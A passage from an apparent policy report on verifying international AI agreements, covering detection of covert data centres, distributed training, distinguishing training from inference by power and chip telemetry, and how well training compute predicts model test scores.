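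Some readers were more optimistic. One put the chance that espionage would expose a project at over 70%, and pointed out that most chips probably fail after about five years of use, so a project without new supplies would shrink. Another expected hidden stocks to fall as staff changed their minds or leaked information and as intelligence agencies kept looking. A third reader thought the plan had prepared for the wrong kind of cheating, because governments rarely break an agreement openly and are more likely to cheat in small, deniable ways. A chip count would not detect a government that did forbidden research on declared chips.

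### Combining several sources

A government looking for a covert site would use several sources at once. If three methods each have a 50% chance of finding the site, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

Failures are rarely independent. Suppose that one site in five is of a kind that none of the three methods can find, such as a small one inside a working factory with its own power station. For each method still to find half of all sites, it must find 62.5% of the others. The chance that all three miss a site is then

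0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^3 ≈ 24%,

almost twice as high. If the methods always fail on the same sites, the chance is 50%, and the second and third add nothing.

Satellite images, thermal images and grid measurements can all miss a data centre hidden at a factory site, because all three look for unexplained heavy electricity use. A purchasing record or an informant could reveal the site even if its power use looked normal. An additional source is therefore most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the others, even if it is less reliable on its own.

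The estimates of smuggling into China share assumptions too. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch AI later estimated 660,000, and their confidence intervals overlap. But the ChinaTalk estimate started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI modelled part of its estimate on the same work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent investigations would be.

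Repeated searches also may not be independent of each other. If they were, a 20% chance of discovery each year would give an 89% chance over ten years. But a satellite that missed an underground site in the first year because of the rock above it would probably miss it in the tenth.

Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of three methods wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, and the errors are independent, at least one method will flag about 14% of them. Among 1,000 innocent industrial sites, that is more than 140 to investigate. A government could wait until two methods flagged a site before acting, but it would then miss more of the hidden data centres.

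### Training across many small sites

A covert project could also divide its chips among many buildings. This is difficult with ordinary training because the chips must exchange results after every step. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange between sites could involve 3.2 terabytes. Sending that much data over a fast connection of 100 gigabits per second would take more than four minutes, while the calculation for each step might take a few seconds.

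Distributed training reduces the traffic between sites by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before they combine their changes. The sites can also compress those changes and send them during the next calculations. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, described work at Google DeepMind that made distributed training 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. In the example above, a hundredfold reduction would cut the exchange to about 2.6 seconds per step, roughly as long as the calculation.

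In an early public demonstration in 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By the parameter formula, this took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of V4-Pro's pretraining. The company reported that the chips spent between 83% and 96% of their time computing. At 83%, a run would take about 20% longer than one with no waiting, which a government intent on secrecy would probably accept. The trained model can also be worse, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges.

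Memory sets a minimum size for each site if every site holds a full copy of the model. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights and the other values used to adjust them. For V4-Pro that is 25.6 terabytes, or the memory of at least 320 H100s. Even with room for the other data training needs, such a site could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

If the covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario spread its 500,000 H100-equivalents over 100 sites, each site would draw about 4 MW, too little to attract much attention. The swings in each site's power demand would also be small. Clark points out that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by monitoring large data centres, and distributed training undermines that assumption.

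Dividing the project would also create more chances of discovery, since every site needs staff, equipment and a fast network connection. If each of 100 sites had an independent 2% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one was discovered would be 87%. But each site would hold only 1% of the project's chips and might look like any other small data centre. Its connections to other sites would not be suspicious in themselves if legal training used such connections too, and Pilz and colleagues expect companies to divide large runs among several locations as they run short of power.

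Chip counting is less sensitive to this kind of dispersal, because a gap of 500,000 H100-equivalents in the records is the same size whether the chips are in one building or a hundred. But inspectors would find it harder to locate all the legitimate chips in small data centres, and every one they missed would add to the number unaccounted for.

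## Telling a training run from other uses of the same chips

The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions (inference) or run researchers' experiments, so locating them does not show what their owner is using them for. Training makes a site's power demand rise and fall in a regular cycle. Most of the other signs of training require closer access to the site.

### Signs of a training run

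The biggest physical difference between training and inference is in the traffic between chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so both divide it among a group of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. In inference, each group works independently and mostly takes in and sends out text, and a 1,000-token answer is only a few kilobytes. In training, the groups must combine their corrections to the weights after each step, which for a large model can mean exchanging terabytes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that efficient inference needs dozens to a few hundred closely connected chips, while large training runs link thousands. Heavy traffic among thousands of chips is strong evidence of training, although the methods that let distant sites train together reduce this traffic.

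Training also keeps chips busy around the clock for weeks, whereas customer demand varies with the time of day. Constant use is weaker evidence, because a company can fill the quiet hours with work that isn't urgent, such as generating text to train its next model.

Large clusters use a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs and logs who requested each job, how many chips it used, and when it started and stopped. A training run normally appears in the log as a very large job that lasts for weeks and often restarts, as Meta's Llama 3 run did about every three hours. Scher and Thiergart doubt that job size would help in monitoring a state because, unlike a cloud company with many unrelated customers, a state could divide one run into many jobs that look unrelated.

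Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other values needed to resume training after an interruption. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each checkpoint might be about 20 terabytes. A cluster that serves customers loads a finished set of weights and leaves it unchanged, so a series of huge files, each slightly different from the last, is hard to explain as anything but training.

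Satellites cannot record any of this directly, because they pass over too rarely to follow a cycle that repeats every second. Other observers have more options:

| Sign | Foreign intelligence agency | Insider | Inspector with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between chips | Intercepts of traffic that leaves the building | Network engineers | Taps on the cables between chips |
| Power draw | Utility records or a sensor on the grid | Building engineers | A meter on the site's supply |
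| Scheduler log | Hacking | Researchers and system administrators | A copy from the operator, which could be false |
| Checkpoints | Hacking | Researchers with access to the storage | The stored files, or traces of them on the chips |

Encryption would hide the content of intercepted traffic, but not necessarily its volume or timing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state could obtain grid data by espionage, but warns that coarse energy data may reveal only large violations.

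### Shavit's proposal for logging weights

Much of the research on checking for training runs builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Shavit asked how a government could check that nobody had carried out a training run above an agreed limit.

Under the proposal, the built-in software of each AI chip would copy the weights in its memory at random moments, perhaps once every ten days. It would store a hash of the copy, a short code that identifies the weights without revealing them. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that accounted for each hash. Inspectors could then check the transcript by repeating parts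 of the training.

The sample can be small. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer with 100,000 H100s exceeds it by another 10^25 FLOP over 30 days. Even at peak speed, the excess takes about 3,900 chips, or 3.9% of the stock. Each of these chips has a 95% chance of having logged at least one hash in that time, so a chip picked at random has a 3.7% chance of holding incriminating evidence. For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need to examine

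ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.037) ≈ 61 chips.

If the chips ran at a realistic utilisation, the run would need more of them and be easier to catch. Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of this size across 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would be 30 million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than the world had at the end of 2025. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

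AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network. Until someone found one, chip owners would need permission to exempt some chips from logging, and inspectors could verify only how the rest were used.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers found that developers could probably get around the first three, which are technical, until research made substantial progress, and that many of the devices needed did not yet exist. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, but their effectiveness is unclear.

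### Recognising training from measurements

Three studies in 2026 tried to recognise training without looking at the code or the weights, a problem Shavit had left open. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) had already identified programs from the power draw of a rack of computers, with precision and recall of up to 90% when only one program was running. But nobody in that study was trying to avoid detection.

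In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took once-a-second readings of nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. This works partly because adjusting the weights takes about twice as much computation as making a prediction, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as prediction alone.

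The classifier recognised 98.9% of training and mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. At those rates, it would produce many false alarms if training were rare. If 100 chips out of 10,000 were training, it would flag 99 of them along with about 300 doing other work. Inspectors could watch for longer or require stronger evidence before acting, and a large run would show up on thousands of chips at once.

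Disguise lowered the detection rate to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. A chip's owner might also falsify the measurements, because the owner controls the software that reads them. Rahman and Tajdari's result therefore depends on tamper-resistant chips.

An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier was 97% accurate at separating training, inference and other work, including on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because power dropped briefly while the chip updated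 the weights, since the chip spends much of that step waiting for memory. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a five-second recording of a larger run might not.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. An improved detector caught at least 99% of the recordings made with three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% of those made with the fourth. A rule written for the fourth disguise raised that rate to at least 98%, but the rule might not work as well against a disguise its designers had not anticipated.

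A probe on every chip would be very intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter on a building's electricity supply instead. The method looks for the regular cycle in power demand and follows it as the run speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second.

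A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. The researchers reduced this to about one per thousand days by combining a full day's readings, and they still caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they had found. In small experiments, that disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

These results come from simulated power data, and the researchers had not checked their model of inference against measurements from real sites. The meter also detects any regular cycle, so large batches of routine inference or a chip's own power controls could trigger it.

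In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that a government could defeat measurements of this kind by making its training about 20% slower. The new studies suggest that doing so would slow training by more than that, but a determined government might accept the delay. The largest real system in the three studies had eight chips, so we don't yet know how well the methods work on thousands.

### Why the distinction is weakening

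These methods suit pretraining, in which thousands of chips repeat the same step. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to many problems before each change to its weights, and generating those answers is the same work it does for customers.

Generating answers often takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *History Rhymes* (2025), which describes a system for speeding up this kind of training, reports that generation took 84% to 91% of the time when the model could write up to 16,000 tokens per answer, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70% to over 90%, but its own smaller tests gave 49% and 58%.

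Generation also disrupts the regular cycle in power demand. Some answers are much longer than others, so chips finish at different times. In one step that *History Rhymes* examined, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Updates to the weights can be minutes apart, whereas Kimpson and colleagues searched for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The developer still leaves some evidence by saving checkpoints and sending new weights to the chips that generate answers, but these transfers are much less frequent than the exchanges in pretraining.

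Reinforcement learning also makes the size of a run harder to estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that it achieves much lower utilisation than pretraining because so much of it is generation. At 10% utilisation, the site with 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, compared with 3.1 × 10^26 at 40%.

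Extra inference compute can also make a finished model more capable without further training. For these reasons, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

An observer who correctly detects training may have found only an experiment. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax, over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and the generation of training data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing capacity about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If the 2024 share still applied, final runs would have used about 5% of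 that capacity. They probably accounted for a larger share of the operations the chips performed, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

### What an observer can conclude about a run

An observer can recognise training without knowing how much of it took place. The meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated could detect a cycle but not measure the size of the run behind it. Total energy use is only a rough guide to the run's size, because the energy per operation varies with the chip's voltage, the precision of the arithmetic and even the numbers being multiplied.

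Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation an operator could hide behind declared work in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips and assumed a perfect meter. In the worst case, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work could use faster, less precise arithmetic. With much more access, including the ability to re-run the declared work, they reduced the figure to 0.059. For the site with 100,000 H100s, 0.059 of 90 days' peak capacity would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro.

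An observer with good power and network measurements might, at best, conclude that the site had carried out a training run of between 1.6 and 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Even a precise figure would not show whether the run had succeeded, because a run that is producing a poor model can draw the same power and generate the same traffic as one that is producing a good model, until the developer stops it. The measurements also would not reveal the training data or what the model was for. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware, and differ at most in their code and data.

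## How well training compute predicts test scores within one family of models

An analyst who has estimated the size of a training run would like to use that estimate to forecast the model's abilities. Developers forecast the abilities of their own models, sometimes very accurately, by working from a family of models that share a design, a training method and a mixture of data, and differ mainly in size. Within a family, training compute is a good guide to how well a model predicts text, but a less reliable guide to its test scores.

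### The scaling law for prediction error

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a confident, correct prediction has a loss close to zero. The validation loss is the average loss over text that researchers kept out of training.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or test score to its size, data or training compute. The most common one for loss is:

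L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data, because even a perfect model can't predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many small training runs.

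Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and obtained E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. For a model with 500 million parameters and 10 billion training tokens, these values give

1.35 + 0.71 + 0.74 = 2.80.

The table also shows a smaller and a larger model. The last column converts the loss into the probability the model typically gives the correct token.

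| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1 billion | 3 × 10^17 | 4.73 | 0.9% |
| 500 million | 10 billion | 3 × 10^19 | 2.80 | 6% |
| 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10^21 | 1.99 | 14% |

Each row has 100 times as much compute as the one before. The first increase lowers the loss by 1.93 and the second by 0.81, because the loss is approaching its estimated floor of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.6). The last row is an extrapolation to a model eight times larger than any that Qin and colleagues trained.

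OpenAI tested a similar law on a much larger model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and measured the loss on its own computer code, which was not in the training data.

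This regularity depends on how well developers choose the settings for each run, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, they found no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

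Even well-tuned small runs support only limited extrapolation. The same researchers fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, largely because the estimates of E varied.

Leading developers have also drawn the wrong lesson from scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues recount that an influential 2020 study recommended increasing the number of parameters much faster than the amount of data, so developers trained several large models on too little data. A 2022 study then found that the two should grow at the same rate.

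### From loss to test scores

A government cares less about a model's loss than about what the model can do, such as write working software. Researchers call tasks like this downstream tasks. Predicting scores on them from loss or compute is harder than predicting loss from compute.

Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, so a model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model must get every one right. If its chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models are called emergent. Some of these jumps disappear when researchers give partial credit or let the model try each problem many times, but others remain.

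OpenAI dealt with this problem when it predicted GPT-4's coding ability. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and measured how often each model solved each problem over many attempts. A problem that a small model solves once in a thousand attempts would look impossible in an ordinary test, but the pass rate still provides a point on a curve. OpenAI fitted this formula, in which C is training compute and a and k are constants:

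average of −log(pass rate) = a/C^k

OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's scores before training finished, basing them on models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

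This was an impressive result, but the method needs problems that the small models can sometimes solve, so it could not have predicted an ability they lacked completely. OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether a model judges a past decision by what was known at the time instead of by its outcome, but GPT-4 did much better.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. They checked how closely training compute correlated with the result of each step in the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score.

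On a test of school science questions, the log probability that the model gave to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers compared the correct answer with the wrong answers on offer, and it fell further when they counted only whether the model chose the right answer.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from training compute because they depend on how a model spreads probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It gets the question right if it gives each wrong answer 0.2, but wrong if it gives one of them 0.6. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of every wrong answer will change as the model grows. These changes do not simply cancel out over many questions, because a shift of probability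 from one wrong answer to another can change the score or have no effect, depending on whether either was close in probability to the correct one.

Scores also vary between checkpoints from the same training run. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested checkpoints of seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores rose overall during training but kept fluctuating in the short term in eight of nine task categories, and larger models' scores were not reliably steadier.

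For the largest model, the average multiple-choice score over the last fifth of training was 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, so two checkpoints with almost the same training compute could easily differ by four or five points. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. A developer can reduce the noise by averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints, but an outsider normally sees only the version the developer releases.

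### How far ahead a developer can predict

Several newer studies have tested how well small models predict the scores of larger ones. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, a family of eight public models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, because its developers had released many checkpoints and disclosed how much data each was trained on. They tried to predict the results of the model trained with the most compute, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, from those of models trained with less. The tests were 128 school mathematics problems and 128 harder ones from competitions.

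On the school problems, the forecasts from compute were reliable only if the largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute. The error then levelled off at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a model that solves 20% of problems, an error of that size would mean a forecast between 17% and 24%. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

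Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, obtained a more optimistic result at Apple. They fitted accuracy directly to training compute, without predicting the loss first:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first adjusted so that guessing would score zero. Suppose, for example, that a run of 10^20 FLOP scores 20% and a run of 10^21 FLOP scores 40%. The negative logarithms of these scores are 1.61 and 0.92, so ten times the compute multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.57. The formula then predicts 59% at 10^22 FLOP and 74% at 10^23. If noise had lowered the second score by three points, to 37%, the prediction for 10^23 FLOP would have been six points lower, at 68%.

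The Apple researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks (standard tests). They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, with an error of 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on school mathematics. They also compared this direct method with two versions of the older one, which predicts a measure of loss and then converts it into a score. In this comparison, the direct method had an average error of 1.5 points. Both versions of the older method had average errors of more than 4 points, because errors in the first stage carry over into the second.

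In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, used eight smaller models to predict the test scores of one with 70 billion parameters. They noticed that scores on different questions within the same test improve in different ways as models grow. They had each small model attempt every question 100 times, grouped the questions with similar patterns of improvement, and extrapolated scores only for the groups with a clear trend. They then used those scores to estimate the score on the full test.

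Across eight benchmarks, the ByteDance method had an average error of 1.55 points and a maximum error of 2.68. Four other methods had average errors of 3.1 to 5.3 points. The ByteDance method was less accurate when the target was a mixture-of-experts model and the small models were not, even though the same company had trained them all. Its average error doubled to 3.1 points, and its maximum error rose to 8.1.

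### Why some studies find regular scaling and others do not

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks. Only 18 tasks (39%) showed smooth improvement that a simple formula could describe. In the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

Small changes to a study could also change its conclusion. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text. The collection that seemed better for answering questions in a conversation changed depending on whether they measured validation loss on ordinary web text or on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three showed different trends in the two studies. Scores on a test of common sense improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell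 in the other, which had offered fewer answer choices.

Qin and colleagues, by contrast, found that validation loss predicted test scores well. Their models differed in size and in whether they had trained on fresh text, repeated text or paraphrases, but all of them fell on the same curve when the researchers plotted test scores against validation loss.

These results are compatible because the studies asked different questions:

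| Study | What the researchers tested | Largest extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Pass rates on selected coding problems | 1,000 times the compute | Accurate for most groups of problems |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025 | Pass rates on mathematics problems | About 100 times the compute for reliable forecasts | Error of about 10% in the logarithm |
| Krajewski and colleagues, 2025 | Accuracy on 12 popular benchmarks | 6.7 times the compute | Average error of 2.0 points |
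| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 8 benchmarks | From smaller models to 70 billion parameters | Average error of 1.55 points |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | Whether test results follow validation loss | None for test scores | A single curve |
| Lourie and colleagues, 2025 | Whether 46 tasks improve smoothly | None | Smooth improvement in 39% of tasks |

The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. Apple's researchers used well-known benchmarks and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points better than guessing. This left out the range in which a model shows no ability yet, where the sceptical study found some of its sudden jumps. They acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task.

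The metrics also differed. Qin and colleagues trained models that were too small to do better than chance on difficult mathematics and coding tests, so they instead measured the probability the models gave to a correct written answer. This measure is itself a kind of prediction loss, so its tracking validation loss is not surprising. For easier tests they used accuracy, but they averaged it over five tests, which hides some of the irregularity in each one. Their result is good evidence that loss tracks general progress in small models, but weak evidence that it would predict when a large model will start to solve hard problems.

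The accuracy of a prediction also depends on how far it extrapolates. A developer predicting the scores of a model 6.7 times larger than its last one extrapolates by less than one order of magnitude. OpenAI extrapolated successfully over a thousandfold range, but it had selected the problems and designed its whole training system to scale predictably.

Most importantly, the successful forecasts were for models trained on nearly the same data. When Apple's researchers trained similar models on web text alone, without the code and mathematics in their usual mixture, accuracy still rose predictably on eight general tests, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics. The same amount of compute therefore produced models with very different abilities, depending on the training data. Lourie and Cho, who both worked on the sceptical study, argued in 2026 that loss does determine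 capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

Any one measure of loss may not be enough to predict test scores. Xu and colleagues found that models with the same training loss could have different scores. On one test, smaller models did better than larger ones at the same loss. On school mathematics, models trained with a constant learning rate did better than models whose learning rate had fallen during training. Training loss can differ from validation loss, so these results do not directly contradict the single curve that Qin and colleagues found.

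A developer can therefore forecast its next model's score well on a test that its current models already partly pass. Forecasts are least reliable for tasks at which small models fail completely, and the tasks that would worry a rival government most, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, are often of this kind.

### What a foreign analyst lacks

A foreign analyst usually knows neither the developer's training recipe nor the results of the small runs that the developer uses to fit its forecasts. OpenAI published its successful forecasts in a report that withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, so a reader could not have repeated the calculation.

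A government could afford to train hundreds of small models. Qin and colleagues used just over 250,000 H100-hours for all their experiments, which a site with 100,000 H100s could run in about two and a half hours. The main obstacle is that the government would have to guess the rival's recipe, so a scaling law fitted to its models would describe the wrong family.

One outsider forecast GPT-4's abilities from public information. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* explains that the forecast used scaling laws from smaller models and assumed that GPT-4 would include no significant algorithmic advances. The forecaster predicted that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but it scored 86.4%. Its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored 70.0%, so the forecast predicted a little over half of the improvement. This was a reasonable result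 for someone with no inside knowledge, but the forecaster knew a great deal about OpenAI's earlier models, and an analyst studying a secretive laboratory might not have comparable information.

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, show how much less accurate predictions can be outside a family. They fitted a formula to versions of Meta's 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models and tested it on arithmetic, common sense and translation. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, which took about five times as much compute to train as the 13-billion-parameter model, predictions were off by at most 3.1 points. For four models from other developers, most predictions were off by less than 10 points, but one was off by 26. The formula also had to allow for the number of worked examples in the prompt, because more examples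 often raised the score.

An analyst would also be unsure how much compute the run used. For the site with 100,000 H100s, the highest plausible estimate was about three times the lowest. In the small example above, starting from a score of 59%, a threefold difference in compute would change the predicted score by about eight points. The analyst would have to add this error to any error in the scaling law.

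An analyst could start from a rival's published models. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about a thirtieth of the compute that the same site could supply in 90 days. If DeepSeek used such a site for one secret run, V4-Pro would be close enough in compute to forecast from under the hundredfold rule that worked for Pythia. But fitting a curve requires several models trained in the same way, and developers change their data and design from one generation to the next. The analyst could forecast how good a larger V4 would be, but would not know whether DeepSeek had built one.

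Public research also covers much smaller models than those governments worry about. Apple's largest run used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Apple's researchers note that their formula covers only pretraining and that later training can change the scores. An analyst who correctly predicted the scores of a rival's pretrained model would still have to estimate the effect of reinforcement learning, which depends on tasks and methods that the rival may keep secret.

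## Why models trained with similar compute differ in capability

A foreign analyst usually has to compare models from different developers, who use different data, methods and post-training. Training compute is a much weaker guide to test scores across developers than within one model family. Several studies of released models have measured the difference.

### What released models show

An early study of this kind, published by David Owen of Epoch AI in 2024, covered eleven model designs whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating to ten times the compute, Owen could forecast the average score on a collection of hard reasoning tasks to within about 6 percentage points. Forecasts for individual tasks were off by about 18 points, because errors on different tasks no longer cancelled out. An analyst trying to forecast a single dangerous skill faces the same problem.

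In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowing a model's design and data improves forecasts of its performance. They collected 92 open-weight models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters and no post-training. They fitted a statistical model to some of these and used it to predict the others' scores on 12 benchmarks.

When given only the number of parameters and training tokens, the forecaster was off by an average of 4.0 points on the multiple-choice test MMLU and 8.1 points on the HumanEval coding problems. Adding details of design and data reduced these errors to 3.5 and 6.9 points. Across all the benchmarks, the extra information cut the error by 3% to 28%, so most of the error remained.

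The most useful extra information was about data. Models whose training data was more than about a fifth computer code did better at coding but worse on several tests of ordinary language. Liu and colleagues also estimated the makeup of models' training data without the developers' help, by having each model generate thousands of texts from an empty prompt and sorting them by type. The share that resembled web pages closely matched the share of web pages in the training data, where developers had disclosed it. An intelligence agency could do the same with a rival's model if it could run it.

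The largest study is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their formula splits each model's result into four parts:

log-odds of score = 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + release period + developer + remainder

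The formula also has a constant. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%. With a coefficient of 0.79, ten times the compute would raise a score from 40% to about 59% if nothing else changed.

Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. The release period and the developer together explained another 21%, most of it due to the developer. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45% of the variation, and 36% was specific to individual models.

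Some developers had an advantage that compute could not explain, which the researchers call a "secret sauce". Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for release date, a major developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as its models at the 10th. By the formula, if one model scored 30%, another from the same company with the same training compute could score 60%.

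Compute mattered more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to it. They reached this figure partly by comparing Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they believe used about 5,000 times as much compute. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so they relied on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 slightly below Grok 4's. If the outside estimate is too high, the study overstates compute's contribution. Compute was still the main driver of frontier progress when the researchers left out all models with such estimates, but they also excluded reasoning models, which are now the most capable.

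### Better algorithms

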